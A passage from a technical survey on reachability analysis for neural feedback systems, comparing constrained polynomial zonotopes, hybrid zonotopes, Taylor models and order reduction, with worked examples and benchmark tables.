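A polynomial zonotope can represent smooth curves but not the corner in the graph of a ReLU, and the intersection or union of two polynomial zonotopes may not be a polynomial zonotope. Constrained zonotopes have exact intersections but are always convex. Two other kinds of set can be nonconvex and still have exact intersections. A constrained polynomial zonotope is a polynomial zonotope whose factors must satisfy polynomial equations. A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some factors can only be -1 or 1. Both can represent the ReLU graph exactly, but even checking whether such a set is empty requires a solver.

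### Polynomial equations on the factors

Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, define a set of this kind as the points

c + m₁g₁ + … + mₕgₕ, with every factor αₖ in [-1,1] and m′₁a₁ + … + m′ₛaₛ = b.

Each mᵢ and m′ⱼ is a product of powers of the factors. The exponent matrix E lists the powers for the generators, and a separate matrix R lists the powers for the constraints. Both matrices have a row for every factor, but the constraints may use products that the generators don't. The definition has no independent generators.

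Adding one equation as a constraint can produce a shape that no polynomial zonotope can represent. The points t(α₁,α₂) with α₁² + α₂² = 1 form a circle of radius t. In the unicycle example, this circle contains all the positions where the car can be after t seconds if its heading is completely unknown.

Constrained polynomial zonotopes are closed under linear maps, Minkowski sums, Cartesian products, convex hulls, quadratic and higher-order maps, intersections and unions. Of the ten set representations Kochdumper and Althoff compare, theirs is the only one with an explicit formula for all of these operations.

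A program intersects two of these sets as it would two constrained zonotopes, by adding n equations in n dimensions that equate their expressions. The generators of both sets therefore reappear as constraint terms. Before the program merges terms with equal exponents, the sizes are:

| Result | Factors | Generators | Equations | Constraint terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski sum | p₁ + p₂ | h₁ + h₂ | m₁ + m₂ | s₁ + s₂ |
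| Intersection | p₁ + p₂ | h₁ | m₁ + m₂ + n | s₁ + s₂ + h₁ + h₂ |
| Union | p₁ + p₂ + 2 | h₁ + h₂ + 1 | m₁ + m₂ + 2 | s₁ + s₂ + 2p₁p₂ + 2p₁ + 2p₂ + 4 |

Suppose a polynomial zonotope in 12 dimensions has 100 factors and 1,000 generators. Intersecting it with a box increases how many numbers must be stored from about 112,000 to 250,000. Unions grow faster because the number of new constraint terms includes 2p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of factors in the two sets. If each set has 100 factors, the union needs about 20,400 new constraint terms.

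### The ReLU graph as a union

On [-1,1], the ReLU graph is the union of two segments, (-½,0) + α₃(½,0) on the left and (½,½) + α₄(½,½) on the right. Kochdumper and Althoff's formula for the union adds two factors with the constraint α₁α₂ = 1. Within [-1,1], this equation has only two solutions: both factors are 1, or both are -1. The union is

(0,¼) - α₁(½,¼) + α₃(½,0) + α₄(½,½).

The first two terms give the centre of the left segment if α₁ is 1 and of the right segment if α₁ is -1. A second equation, which has eight terms here, forces the factor of the unused segment to be 0. The earlier proof that no polynomial zonotope equals the ReLU graph relied on an open region of factor values, which these equations rule out.

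The general formula is longer than necessary here. Two factors and one equation also give the exact graph:

x = ½(α₁ - α₂), u = ½(1 + α₁), with (1 + α₁)(1 + α₂) = 0.

Either α₁ is -1, so u is 0 and x lies in [-1,0], or α₂ is -1, so u equals x. The next state x - u is -½(1 + α₂), which has the correct range, [-1,0]. At x = 0, both factors must be -1, so u can only be 0.

A program could use such a pair of factors for every neuron and add one equation linking the neuron's input to the previous layer. A ReLU network would need two factors and two equations per neuron. Discrete-time polynomial plant dynamics also map a set in this class to another set in the class, so in principle these sets can represent the exact reachable sets of such a plant with a ReLU controller.

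### Why verifiers rarely use them

Kochdumper and Althoff prove that every operation on their list takes polynomial time in the size of the representation. These operations only build new sets. A verifier also has to find the range of each neuron's input and check whether the final set overlaps the unsafe states. For an exact answer, it must decide whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in a box, which is hard in general. Ignoring the equations gives sound bounds quickly but loses the precision they add. In the two-factor formula above, ignoring them would allow any u in [0,1] at x = 0.

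The 2020 paper contains no emptiness test, order reduction or neural network. Its numerical example maps a triangle through a function defined by one formula above a parabola and another below it. CORA uses two intersections to split the triangle along the parabola, maps each part using a quadratic approximation, and joins the results in 0.63 seconds. This resembles one step of a plant with two modes, but a network has many more switches. In the 2026 competition, CORA still used polynomial zonotopes without constraints for its neural network benchmarks.

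*Data-Driven Tube-Based Zonotopic Predictive Control With Nonconvex Layered Terminal Sets* (Zhang, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2026) uses these sets to describe nonconvex regions that a controlled linear system never leaves. Computing such regions requires checking whether one set contains another. Verifiers could use the same check to show that a reachable set lies inside a goal region.

Gheorghe, Alanwar and Stoican (2026), in *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case*, propose sufficient conditions for this. The centre and generators of the inner set must satisfy

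c₁ = c₂ + G₂γ and G₁ = G₂Γ

for some vector γ and matrix Γ, so that combinations of the outer set's generators produce every point of the inner set. Similar equations relate the constraints of the two sets. Inequalities with logarithms are meant to ensure that the outer set's factors stay within [-1,1]. A solver then searches for suitable matrices.

Gheorghe and colleagues tested six possible inclusions among three two-dimensional sets. Their method confirmed the three true inclusions and rejected the three false ones, taking 0.6 to 1.3 seconds for each. CORA's containment test took 9 to 11 seconds and confirmed none of the true inclusions, which they attribute to preprocessing that enlarges the sets.

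However, their conditions are not sufficient as printed. Let the outer set be the curve (α,α²) and the inner set the square (½β₁,½β₂), both without constraints. The conditions hold with γ = 0 and Γ equal to half the identity matrix, although the curve does not contain the square. The proof shows that suitable factors of the outer set lie within [-1,1] if they exist, but it does not show that they exist. Here, containment would require, for every β₁ and β₂, an α that equals ½β₁ and whose square equals ½β₂. The experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the three test sets are nearly the same set with the range of all its factors scaled by 0.9, 1 and 1.18. A safety proof should not rely on this test until someone corrects it.

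### Factors that can only be -1 or 1

The equation δ² = 1 turns an ordinary factor into one that can only be -1 or 1, so every hybrid zonotope is also a constrained polynomial zonotope. Hybrid zonotopes allow no other products. They consist of the points

c + Gβ + Hδ, with every βᵢ in [-1,1], every δⱼ equal to -1 or 1, and Aβ + Bδ = b.

Fixing the binary factors δ of a hybrid zonotope leaves a constrained zonotope. A hybrid zonotope with k binary factors is therefore a union of up to 2ᵏ constrained zonotopes, one for each combination of binary values that the equations allow.

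Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, write the ReLU graph with four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equations. On [-1,1], their formula simplifies to

x = ½(β₁ + β₂), u = ½(1 + β₁), with β₁ - β₃ = δ - 1 and β₂ - β₄ = δ + 1.

The factors β₃ and β₄ are slack factors, and the two equations are equivalent to β₁ ≤ δ ≤ β₂. If δ is -1, β₁ must be -1, so u is 0 and x lies in [-1,0]. If δ is 1, β₂ must be 1, so u equals x. The point x = 0, u = 0.4 would require β₁ = -0.2 and β₂ = 0.2, and neither value of δ lies between them. If δ could take any value in [-1,1], δ = 0 would admit this point, and the set would become the triangle that star sets use.

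### Exact reachable sets in one piece

In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) treat the same kind of loop as in their work on constrained zonotopes, with a linear discrete-time plant and a ReLU controller. At each undecided neuron, the program splits the set exactly, as before, but immediately joins the halves into one hybrid zonotope, using a new binary factor to select between them. The next neuron therefore acts on a single set instead of a growing list. Shared factors again link the state to the control input.

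Even a single stored set can be large, because each union copies the factors of both halves. In the worst case, the number of binary factors grows like 2ᵛ for v neurons and the number of continuous factors like 4ᵛ, although choosing among 2ᵛ pieces should take only v binary factors.

The safety check intersects the reachable set at each time step with the unsafe set. It then looks for the smallest r for which the combined equations have a solution with every continuous factor in [-r,r] and every binary factor equal to -1 or 1. The sets do not overlap if and only if this r is greater than 1. Finding r is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

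In the one-neuron loop, the next state is ½β₂ - ½. Suppose the unsafe states are [0.2, 1], written as 0.6 + 0.4γ. A state in both sets must satisfy ½β₂ - 0.4γ = 1.1, so r must be at least 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. This exceeds 1, so the loop is safe. Since the reachable set is exact, an r of 1 or less would prove that the loop is unsafe, and the solution would give an initial state that leads to the violation.

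Zhang and Xu's first example is a double integrator with a three-layer controller. The initial set consists of two separate squares, and the horizon is two steps. The error is the relative difference in size between the computed and exact final sets:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes | 0.146 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, exact | 0.312 | 0 |
| Linear programming | 0.032 | 3.34 |
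| Linear programming with splitting | 2.297 | 0.23 |
| Semidefinite programming | 108.77 | 0.79 |
| Semidefinite programming with splitting | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |

Checking a star-shaped unsafe region took 0.016 seconds with one MILP per step and 0.063 seconds with the many linear programs that a list of pieces requires. The two checks used different commercial solvers, so part of the difference may come from the solvers rather than the representation.

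The second example is a vehicle model with four state variables and a two-layer controller, analysed for a single step. Computing the exact set took 0.062 seconds with hybrid zonotopes and 0.110 seconds with constrained zonotopes. Zhang and Xu do not give the number of neurons for either controller. The horizons are shorter than the five steps in their earlier paper, so these examples barely test how well the method handles growth over more steps.

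Zhang and Xu also offer a relaxed version that takes less computation, in which the binary factors range over all of [-1,1]. They state that it gives the convex hull of the reachable set. This holds for the union of two constrained zonotopes but can fail when a second neuron cuts the set again. For the earlier controller u = max(0,x) - max(0,-x), the next state x - u is always 0. After the first neuron, however, the relaxed set allows an output of 0.5 at x = 0. The second neuron outputs 0 there, so the relaxed set of next states contains -0.5.

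### Fewer factors, and larger problems

In 2023, two groups independently removed the exponential growth in storage. Ortiz and colleagues build the graph of the whole network from the graphs of its neurons, using four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations per neuron. *zonoLAB* (2023) presents a MATLAB toolbox that implements this construction. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) uses six continuous factors, one binary factor and five equations per neuron. It computes backward reachable sets from the network's graph. These sets contain all the states from which the system reaches a given target, such as an unsafe region.

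Both groups found that the equations rule out nearly all combinations of the binary factors:

| Example | Binary factors | Combinations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Network approximating cos x₁ + sin x₂ | 40 | 829 |
| Double integrator, 12 neurons, 5 steps | 60 | 8 |
| Pendulum, 12 neurons, 5 steps backward | 60 | 31 |

Sixty binary factors have about 10¹⁸ combinations. Ortiz and colleagues argue that the compact form makes exact analysis practical, and that advances in MILP solvers will extend it to larger networks. The graph stays the same when the input set changes, so a program can build it once and reuse it. Zhang and Xu concede that MILPs are hard in general, but point out that commercial solvers perform well on average and that newer solvers use machine learning.

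The small numbers of allowed combinations are weaker evidence for the compact form than they seem, because exact splitting with star sets or constrained zonotopes can also discard empty pieces. A list for the five-step double integrator would then contain only about eight sets. The compact form helps when a solver can answer a query without examining every piece.

The timings of Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method shifts much of the computation to the solver. For a double integrator whose controller has 15 hidden neurons and a limit on its output, computing five backward sets took 0.007 seconds, while solving the MILPs took 0.560 seconds, 80 times as long. For the pendulum, their method computed 50 backward sets in 0.891 seconds, compared with 69.844 seconds for an earlier exact algorithm. But the earlier algorithm also determines which neurons are active on each piece, a step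 the hybrid zonotope method leaves to the solver.

The solver's speed depends partly on how tight the set is when its binary factors are relaxed. A typical MILP solver fixes some binary variables, lets the others vary continuously, and discards the branch if this easier problem has no solution. In the double-integrator example, Zhang and colleagues build every neuron's graph on the interval [-400,400], which is certain to be wide enough. The relaxed graph then allows outputs up to 200 at an input of 0, although the controller's final output never exceeds 1. Narrower intervals would tighten the relaxation, but finding them takes extra computation.

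A tighter relaxation can require many more factors and equations. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) studies hybrid zonotopes whose relaxation is exactly the convex hull. In an example based on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, the relaxed set has 2,047 factors and 1,792 equations. Ortiz and colleagues' construction uses 102 factors and 60 equations to describe the graph of a network that size, but its relaxation can be much looser.

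The verifier PyRAT includes hybrid zonotopes, but according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), the difficulty of solving the MILPs restricts them to small networks for now. The 40-neuron network above is the largest in the two 2023 papers. A ReLU controller with 100 neurons, like the one in the car-following benchmark, would add 5,000 binary factors over 50 control cycles, even if the plant were linear.

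Exactness also depends on the plant and the activation function. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear plants and general activation functions, but the sets it computes are over-approximations. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes to train safe ReLU networks, and *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to analyse controllers with internal memory.

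## Taylor models compared with polynomial zonotopes

For nonlinear plants, the main alternative to polynomial zonotopes is the Taylor model. A Taylor model is a polynomial p over a box D together with an interval I, the remainder. It encloses a function f if

f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D.

If f has several outputs, each output has its own polynomial and interval, so the remainder is an axis-aligned box. The polynomial is often a Taylor expansion, but any polynomial works if the remainder covers its error.

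Programs add two Taylor models by adding the polynomials and the remainders. To multiply p + I by q + J with a maximum degree of k, a program multiplies p by q and moves the terms of degree above k, here called r, into the remainder. The new remainder is

I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r),

where B(p) is an interval that contains all values of p on the box.

In reachability analysis, the variables x usually stand for the initial state. The Taylor model then maps each initial state to a small box containing the state reached from it at a later time. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls this a functional over-approximation and argues that it copes with larger initial sets and longer horizons than methods that only enclose the range of the states, although polynomials in many variables take a lot of computation.

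Taylor models also have mature software. Flow* and CAPD both use them to enclose the solutions of differential equations with guaranteed error bounds. Taylor models are very tight on small sets, because the error of a degree-k expansion scales with the set's width to the power k + 1. Halving the width cuts the error of a degree-4 expansion by a factor of about 32.

### The same sets in a different notation

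Every Taylor model over a box is a polynomial zonotope, and Kochdumper and Althoff give the conversion. If the variable xₖ ranges over [lₖ,uₖ], the program substitutes

xₖ = ½(lₖ + uₖ) + ½(uₖ - lₖ)αₖ

and multiplies out. The products of the α's become dependent generators. A remainder [L,U] in one coordinate adds ½(L + U) to the centre and an independent generator of length ½(U - L) along that axis. For example, the Taylor model (x, x² + [-0.1,0.3]) with x in [1,3] becomes

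(2,4.1) + α₁(1,4) + α₁²(0,1) + β₁(0,0.2).

Multiplying out a polynomial with high powers of many variables can produce a large number of terms. A program avoids this by scaling the initial set to [-1,1] at the start.

The reverse conversion is easier. A polynomial zonotope is a Taylor model with zero remainder if all the factors α and β are treated as variables over [-1,1]. The two notations therefore describe the same sets, provided that a Taylor model can have any number of variables. In practice, Taylor model tools keep the initial state and time as variables and put most other uncertainty into the remainder, while polynomial zonotope tools add a generator for each new error.

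Wang and colleagues state that polynomial zonotopes are not functional over-approximations, because their factors are not the variables of the initial state. The definition does not require the factors to be linked to those variables, but CORA can maintain a link using factor identifiers. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff used this link to pick out the states reachable from a smaller initial set.

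Taylor model tools simplify their sets by removing terms above a maximum degree, regardless of size. With a maximum degree of 4, for example, they remove an α₁⁵ term but keep an α₁ term. Kochdumper and Althoff's order reduction for polynomial zonotopes instead removes the shortest generators, whatever their degree. They observe that generators with large exponents are usually short, so both rules often remove the same terms.

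### What happens to a remainder that rotates

Suppose one step of the system multiplies the state by a matrix. For a polynomial zonotope, the program multiplies the independent generators by the same matrix, which is exact. A Taylor model's remainder box generally becomes a tilted parallelogram, so the program has to enclose it in a new box.

If each step rotates the remainder [-1,1] × [-1,1] by 45 degrees, the true set and the zonotope's two generators return to where they started after eight steps. But if the remainder is enclosed in a new box after each step, each box is √2 times as wide as the last, and the eighth is 16 times as wide as the true set. Smaller steps make this worse. With steps of one degree, the box is about 480 times as wide after a full turn.

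In a real analysis, every step also adds a new error. If each 45-degree step adds another square of the same size, the zonotope extends 9.7 units in each direction once it contains eight squares, compared with 36 for the box. With 16 squares, the zonotope extends 19 units and the box 616. The zonotope grows steadily, while the box grows exponentially. But the zonotope gains two generators per step, so the program eventually has to merge some of them.

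An interval remainder also loses relations between coordinates, which matters even in the one-neuron loop. After the first control cycle, both representations describe the state by the same quadratic in α₁, with an error of ±0.125. In the second cycle, the control input u rises with the state x, so part of this error appears in both x and u and cancels in the next state, x - u. A polynomial zonotope stores the error as one generator with entries for both x and u, so the shared part still cancels, which is how CORA's method obtained the range [-1,0.184] earlier. Plain Taylor model arithmetic stores one interval for x and another for u, and obtains about [-1.1,0.3] even if it keeps every power of α₁.

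Developers of Taylor model tools have known about this problem for decades. One remedy, preconditioning, stores the remainder in coordinates that rotate with the set. Another, shrink wrapping, absorbs the remainder into the polynomial by enlarging its coefficients slightly.

### Taking a Taylor model through a network

Verisig 2.0 propagates a Taylor model through sigmoid and tanh networks layer by layer, much as CORA does with a polynomial zonotope, but it always approximates the activation functions with Taylor expansions. It uses preconditioning to slow the growth of the remainder. It cannot handle ReLU because ReLU has no derivative at zero.

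*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) removed this restriction by adding Bernstein polynomials. The degree-k Bernstein polynomial of a function is built from the function's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points, so it needs no derivatives. For a convex function such as ReLU, the polynomial never lies below the function. If the input interval [l,u] contains zero, the gap between ReLU and the polynomial is largest at zero, so POLAR uses the polynomial's value there as the exact error bound.

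For ReLU, the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial equals CORA's closed-form quadratic whenever u is at most |l|. On [-1,9], where the closed form does worse than the linear relaxation, the Bernstein polynomial's error interval is 0.81 wide, slightly narrower than the relaxation's 0.9. Raising the degree narrows the interval slowly. On [-1,1], the width is 0.25 at degrees 2 and 3, and 0.19 at degree 4.

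For smooth activation functions, POLAR tries a Taylor expansion and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever leaves the narrower remainder after substitution. This is not always the one that fits the activation function better. Huang and colleagues give an example with two cubics for the sigmoid, in which the less accurate cubic leaves a remainder of ±0.025 and the more accurate one about ±0.047. The ±0.047 figure looks like an error, because the multiplication rule above gives about ±0.026. With that correction, the less accurate cubic still leaves the narrower remainder, but only slightly.

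JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Converting a zonotope to a Taylor model is exact, since a zonotope is a Taylor model of degree 1 with no remainder. Converting a Taylor model to a zonotope loses the curvature. In the example (x, x² + [-0.1,0.3]), the enclosing zonotope replaces α₁² with ½ + ½γ, where γ is a new factor, so the second coordinate no longer follows the square of the first. Kochdumper and colleagues consider this loss of dependencies JuliaReach's main bottleneck.

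### Rapid remainder growth and symbolic remainders

Kochdumper and colleagues also write that Taylor model remainders grow rapidly in Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, and that the zonotope part of a polynomial zonotope prevents this growth. POLAR's developers found the same growth in Verisig 2.0, whose remainders had reached 10¹⁵ by the fourth control step on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller. A rival team ran this test, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

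The charge is less convincing against POLAR, which uses symbolic remainders inside the network. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i, and let Qᵢ contain the linear coefficients of the layer's activation polynomials. The linear part of the first layer turns an input remainder I₁ into Q₁W₁I₁. POLAR does not put a box around this set. It stores the matrix and the box separately and multiplies the matrix by those of the later layers. After i layers, the remainder is

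Jᵢ + QᵢWᵢJᵢ₋₁ + … + QᵢWᵢ · … · Q₁W₁I₁,

where Jⱼ is the box of new errors from layer j.

A matrix times a box is a zonotope, and so is a sum of zonotopes. POLAR's remainder inside the network is therefore a zonotope, much like the one CORA represents with independent generators. POLAR still uses intervals to bound the nonlinear terms of the activation polynomials, and it encloses the whole sum in a box at the network's output. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

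Huang and colleagues measured the effect on the quadrotor by switching POLAR's two additions on and off. The table gives the width of the remainder in one state variable after 50 control steps, with Taylor models of degree 4:

| Half-width of initial set | Neither | Bernstein only | Symbolic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.00047 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 |
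| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders alone made the remainder five to eight times narrower in the first three rows. They also shortened the running time, because a tighter set is easier to propagate. In the last row, POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for only about 3% of the activations, but it could not finish without them. The remainder still grew rapidly at larger half-widths, becoming 46 times as wide when the half-width doubled from 0.2 to 0.4.

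POLAR-Express, POLAR's successor, adds parallel computation and uses the exact ReLU error bound. Wang and colleagues compared it with six other tools on 29 combinations of a benchmark and a network, and it reached a verdict on all 29. Verisig 2.0 did so on 13 of the 17 it can handle, JuliaReach on 18 of 28 and CORA on 25 of 28. Wang and colleagues tuned all the tools themselves, which probably favours POLAR-Express, since they know it best. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that remainder growth rules out Taylor models for neural controllers.

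They also report soundness problems in CORA but do not identify a cause. On a 12-variable quadrotor, its computed sets did not contain the simulated runs. On another benchmark, which accounts for three of CORA's 25 verdicts, both its sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools. Simulations do not depend on how a program stores sets, so this discrepancy may come from how Wang and colleagues entered the model. The quadrotor problem would be a fault in the software or its set-up, since the method itself is sound.

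### Replacing the Taylor expansion

Xie and Alanwar use polynomial zonotopes throughout and compare two ways of approximating functions that are not polynomials. Their program replaces each such function g on the current range [m - w, m + w] with a polynomial of degree N plus an error bound. A Taylor expansion matches the derivatives of g at the midpoint m, while Chebyshev interpolation matches the values of g at N + 1 points spread over the whole range, with more of them near the ends. The rest of the program stays the same, so any difference between the results comes from the choice of polynomial.

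The difference depends on where g has singularities in the complex plane. A Taylor series around m converges only inside the disc that reaches to the nearest singularity. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is smooth for all real x, but its denominator is zero at x = ±πi, so its series around m = 0 has a radius of convergence of π. On [-4,4], the series diverges near the ends, where a higher degree makes the error larger.

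Chebyshev interpolation converges if g has no singularity inside some ellipse whose foci are the two ends of the range. The ellipse can be as thin as necessary, so a suitable one exists unless a singularity lies on the range itself. If the nearest singularity is at a distance d directly above the midpoint, each additional degree divides the Chebyshev error by roughly

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²),

which is always greater than 1. Each additional degree multiplies the Taylor error by roughly w/d. When w equals d, the Taylor error doesn't improve at all, while four degrees reduce the Chebyshev error by a factor of about 34.

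For the sigmoid on [-4,4], Xie and Alanwar obtain these largest errors:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

They also prove a cap on the width that a Taylor expansion can cover. If the error must not exceed a tolerance tol, the largest possible half-width w approaches

d · tol^(1/N)

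as the degree N grows, so it never gets past d. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the measured limit for the sigmoid was about 1.4 at degree 16 and 2.1 at degree 32. The Chebyshev limit passed π at about degree 20 and reached 5.1 at degree 32. The cap describes high degrees and small tolerances. A tolerance of 1, for example, allows a degree-4 Taylor expansion on [-4,4], although 4 is greater than π.

The cap is most restrictive for sharp switches. Some controllers blend two modes with a gate σ(x/τ), where σ is the sigmoid and a small τ makes the transition abrupt. The gate's nearest singularities are at ±πτi, a distance of √(m² + π²τ²) from the midpoint m. This distance is smallest at m = 0, where the controller switches.

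### How much a closed loop gains

In closed loops, Xie and Alanwar measured the largest initial set that each version could follow to the end of the run. At degree 4, the half-width with Chebyshev interpolation, relative to that with Taylor expansion, was:

| System | Ratio |
|---|---|
| TORA with sigmoid and tanh networks | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| Oscillator with rational damping | 1.11 to 1.22 |
| Oscillator with a sigmoid gate | 1.09 to 1.16 |
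| Pendulum | 1.07 to 1.16 |
| Cruise control with a tanh network | 1.05 |
| Orbit around a planet | 1.02 |
| Two oscillators with polynomial dynamics | 1 |

TORA is a standard benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. On the published initial set, the enclosures from the Taylor and Chebyshev versions agree to eight significant digits. They differ only on far larger sets. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version failed at 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev version at 102 times. With the tanh controller, the factors were 108 and 181. Raising the Taylor degree from 4 to 8 did not change the width at which the Taylor version failed with the sigmoid controller.

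Near these limits, the choice between the Taylor and Chebyshev versions can determine whether a proof succeeds. For one initial set of the rationally damped oscillator, the Taylor version lost its enclosure at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved that the state stays within bounds and reaches its goal. Splitting the initial set is an alternative, but the Taylor version needed more pieces than the Chebyshev version. It needed two instead of one just below the Chebyshev limit for this oscillator, and three instead of two and four instead of three for larger sets.

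For networks on their own, the gain from using Chebyshev interpolation instead of Taylor expansion depends on how wide the neurons' input ranges are. On single tanh layers, the Taylor enclosure was 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one when the input range had a half-width of 0.5, and 46 times as wide when the half-width was 6. After two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3. On a six-layer tanh network that classifies handwritten digits, Chebyshev interpolation verified brightness and contrast changes that were 1.12 times as large on average. There was no gain on ReLU networks.

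The size of the gain also depends on how carefully the error bounds are computed. In Xie and Alanwar's first runs, the closed-loop ratios were 1.33 to 1.38, but their Taylor error bounds for gates were 9 to 30 times the true error. With better bounds, the ratios fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. The final Taylor version seems a fair baseline, since on the pendulum it handled initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as JuliaReach's Taylor model integrator did. However, JuliaReach covers the pendulum's continuous motion, while Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply only to a discrete-time approximation of it.

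CORA would probably gain less for neural networks, because it already fits activation functions over the whole input range by regression. It still uses Taylor expansions for the plant, so the gain could be larger for a plant with terms such as 1/(1 + x²) or a sharp gate.

### When the remainder box sets the limit

These closed-loop gains are small compared with the gain for a single function. At degree 4, one standard error bound is 16 times smaller for Chebyshev interpolation than for a Taylor expansion. From degree 8 up, both versions failed at about the same initial width on the oscillator with the sigmoid gate. Xie and Alanwar simulated many runs to find out why. The true reachable sets never grew wider than about 1 and eventually shrank to a point. Both enclosures, however, exploded once the box that the program carries from step to step reached a width of about 1.

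Xie and Alanwar attribute this limit to the box in which their program stores error bounds. The sides of the box are parallel to the axes, and the program puts a new box around the result at every step, as in the rotation example. A better polynomial makes each new error smaller but does not stop the old errors from growing. They had predicted that sharper gates would widen the gap between the two versions, but the gap did not widen because the limit set by the box shrank almost as fast as the distance to the singularity. They plan to store a matrix with the box so that it can turn with the dynamics, a technique Lohner developed in the 1980s for validated integration.

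Their program is thus based on polynomial zonotopes but handles its remainder like a plain Taylor model. POLAR, which is based on Taylor models, carries a zonotope through the network. The limit they found does not necessarily apply to CORA, which multiplies its independent generators by the matrix of each linear step and puts a box around old errors mainly when order reduction merges them.

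## What is lost when generators and constraints are reduced

Neurons, nonlinear plants and disturbances add generators or constraints to a set, so a program that never removed any would soon run out of memory. Removing them usually enlarges the set, which could cancel the advantage of a polynomial or constrained zonotope over an ordinary one. How much of the advantage remains depends on which relations are lost in the reduction.

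### Order reduction of a polynomial zonotope

The order of a polynomial zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension. Kochdumper and Althoff recommend a limit of 50, which allows 600 generators in 12 dimensions. At the end of every time step, their program reduces the set as follows:

1. It ranks all generators, dependent and independent together, by their length.
2. It keeps the longest ones, leaving room for n new generators in n dimensions.
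3. It encloses the discarded terms in an ordinary zonotope by giving each one a factor of its own. As in a quadratic map, products with only even exponents get the range [0,1].
4. It encloses this zonotope in a box, whose half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries.
5. It adds the box to the set as n new independent generators.

The one-neuron loop shows which relations disappear. With the closed-form quadratic, the pairs (x,u) are

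(0,0.125) + α₁(1,0.5) + α₁²(0,0.25) + β₁(0,0.125).

Suppose the program keeps only the longest generator, (1,0.5). Since α₁² lies in [0,1], its term adds (0,0.125) to the centre and leaves a generator (0,0.125). Together with the β₁ term, this gives a box with a half-width of 0.25 in u, and the reduced set is

(0,0.25) + α₁(1,0.5) + β₂(0,0.25).

The reduced set is exactly the linear relaxation, u = 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. The range of the next state x - u grows from [-1,0.25] to [-1,0.5], and u = 0.4 at x = 0 becomes possible again. In this set u still tends to rise with x, but all the curvature is lost because α₁² is no longer tied to α₁.

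The box in step 4 also breaks relations between coordinates. In the loop's second control cycle, the error β₁ from the first cycle affects both the state and the control input through the generator (-0.125, -0.049). Its two entries partly cancel in x - u, leaving ±0.076. If the program boxes this generator, the entries get separate factors and contribute ±0.174. Boxes like this also set the limit that Xie and Alanwar encountered, although their program boxes all old errors at every step and this one boxes only the shortest generators.

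After one reduction, no point of the reduced set is farther from the original set than the length of the diagonal of the box that replaces the discarded generators, so replacing very short generators adds little error. However, length is a crude measure of a generator's importance. It depends on the units of the state variables, since an angle in degrees has entries about 57 times as large as the same angle in radians. It also does not reflect whether the plant will later stretch or shrink the generator.

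### Turning independent generators back into dependent ones

Kochdumper and Althoff use "restructuring" to mean converting independent generators back into dependent ones, which the next quadratic map can treat exactly. Restructuring encloses all the independent generators in an n-dimensional box aligned with their main directions, then gives each axis of the box a new dependent factor.

In the one-neuron loop, the state after the first cycle is

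x = 0.5α₁ - 0.25α₁² - 0.125 - 0.125β₁.

There is only one independent generator, so restructuring renames β₁ as α₂ without enlarging the set. The second cycle then squares x exactly and gives the range [-1,0.125], whereas the program computed [-1,0.184] when it left β₁ independent. With several independent generators, restructuring encloses them in a box, which usually enlarges the set, so restructuring too often also loosens the bounds.

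The program puts one box around the independent part of the set and another around the dependent part, and restructures the set if the volume of the first box divided by that of the second exceeds a threshold. In the example, the boxes are 0.25 and 1.25 wide, so the ratio is 0.2. Kochdumper and Althoff use a threshold of 0.01 in one experiment, which would trigger restructuring here, and 1 in two others, which would not.

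The same threshold has different effects in different dimensions because the ratio is computed from the product of each box's widths. If both boxes have the same proportions, a threshold of 0.01 triggers restructuring in two dimensions once the independent box is 10% as wide as the dependent one, but in 12 dimensions the independent box must be 68% as wide.

Each restructuring adds n dependent factors, and the recommended limit is 50 in total. When the set would exceed this limit, the program may have to enclose the generators of older dependent factors in a zonotope, which removes their dependence on the rest of the set.

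### How much accuracy survives repeated reduction

Kochdumper and Althoff tested these operations on four systems without neural networks. In two of the tests, they ran the same analysis with ordinary zonotopes, quadratic zonotopes and sparse polynomial zonotopes:

| System | Zonotopes | Quadratic zonotopes | Sparse polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
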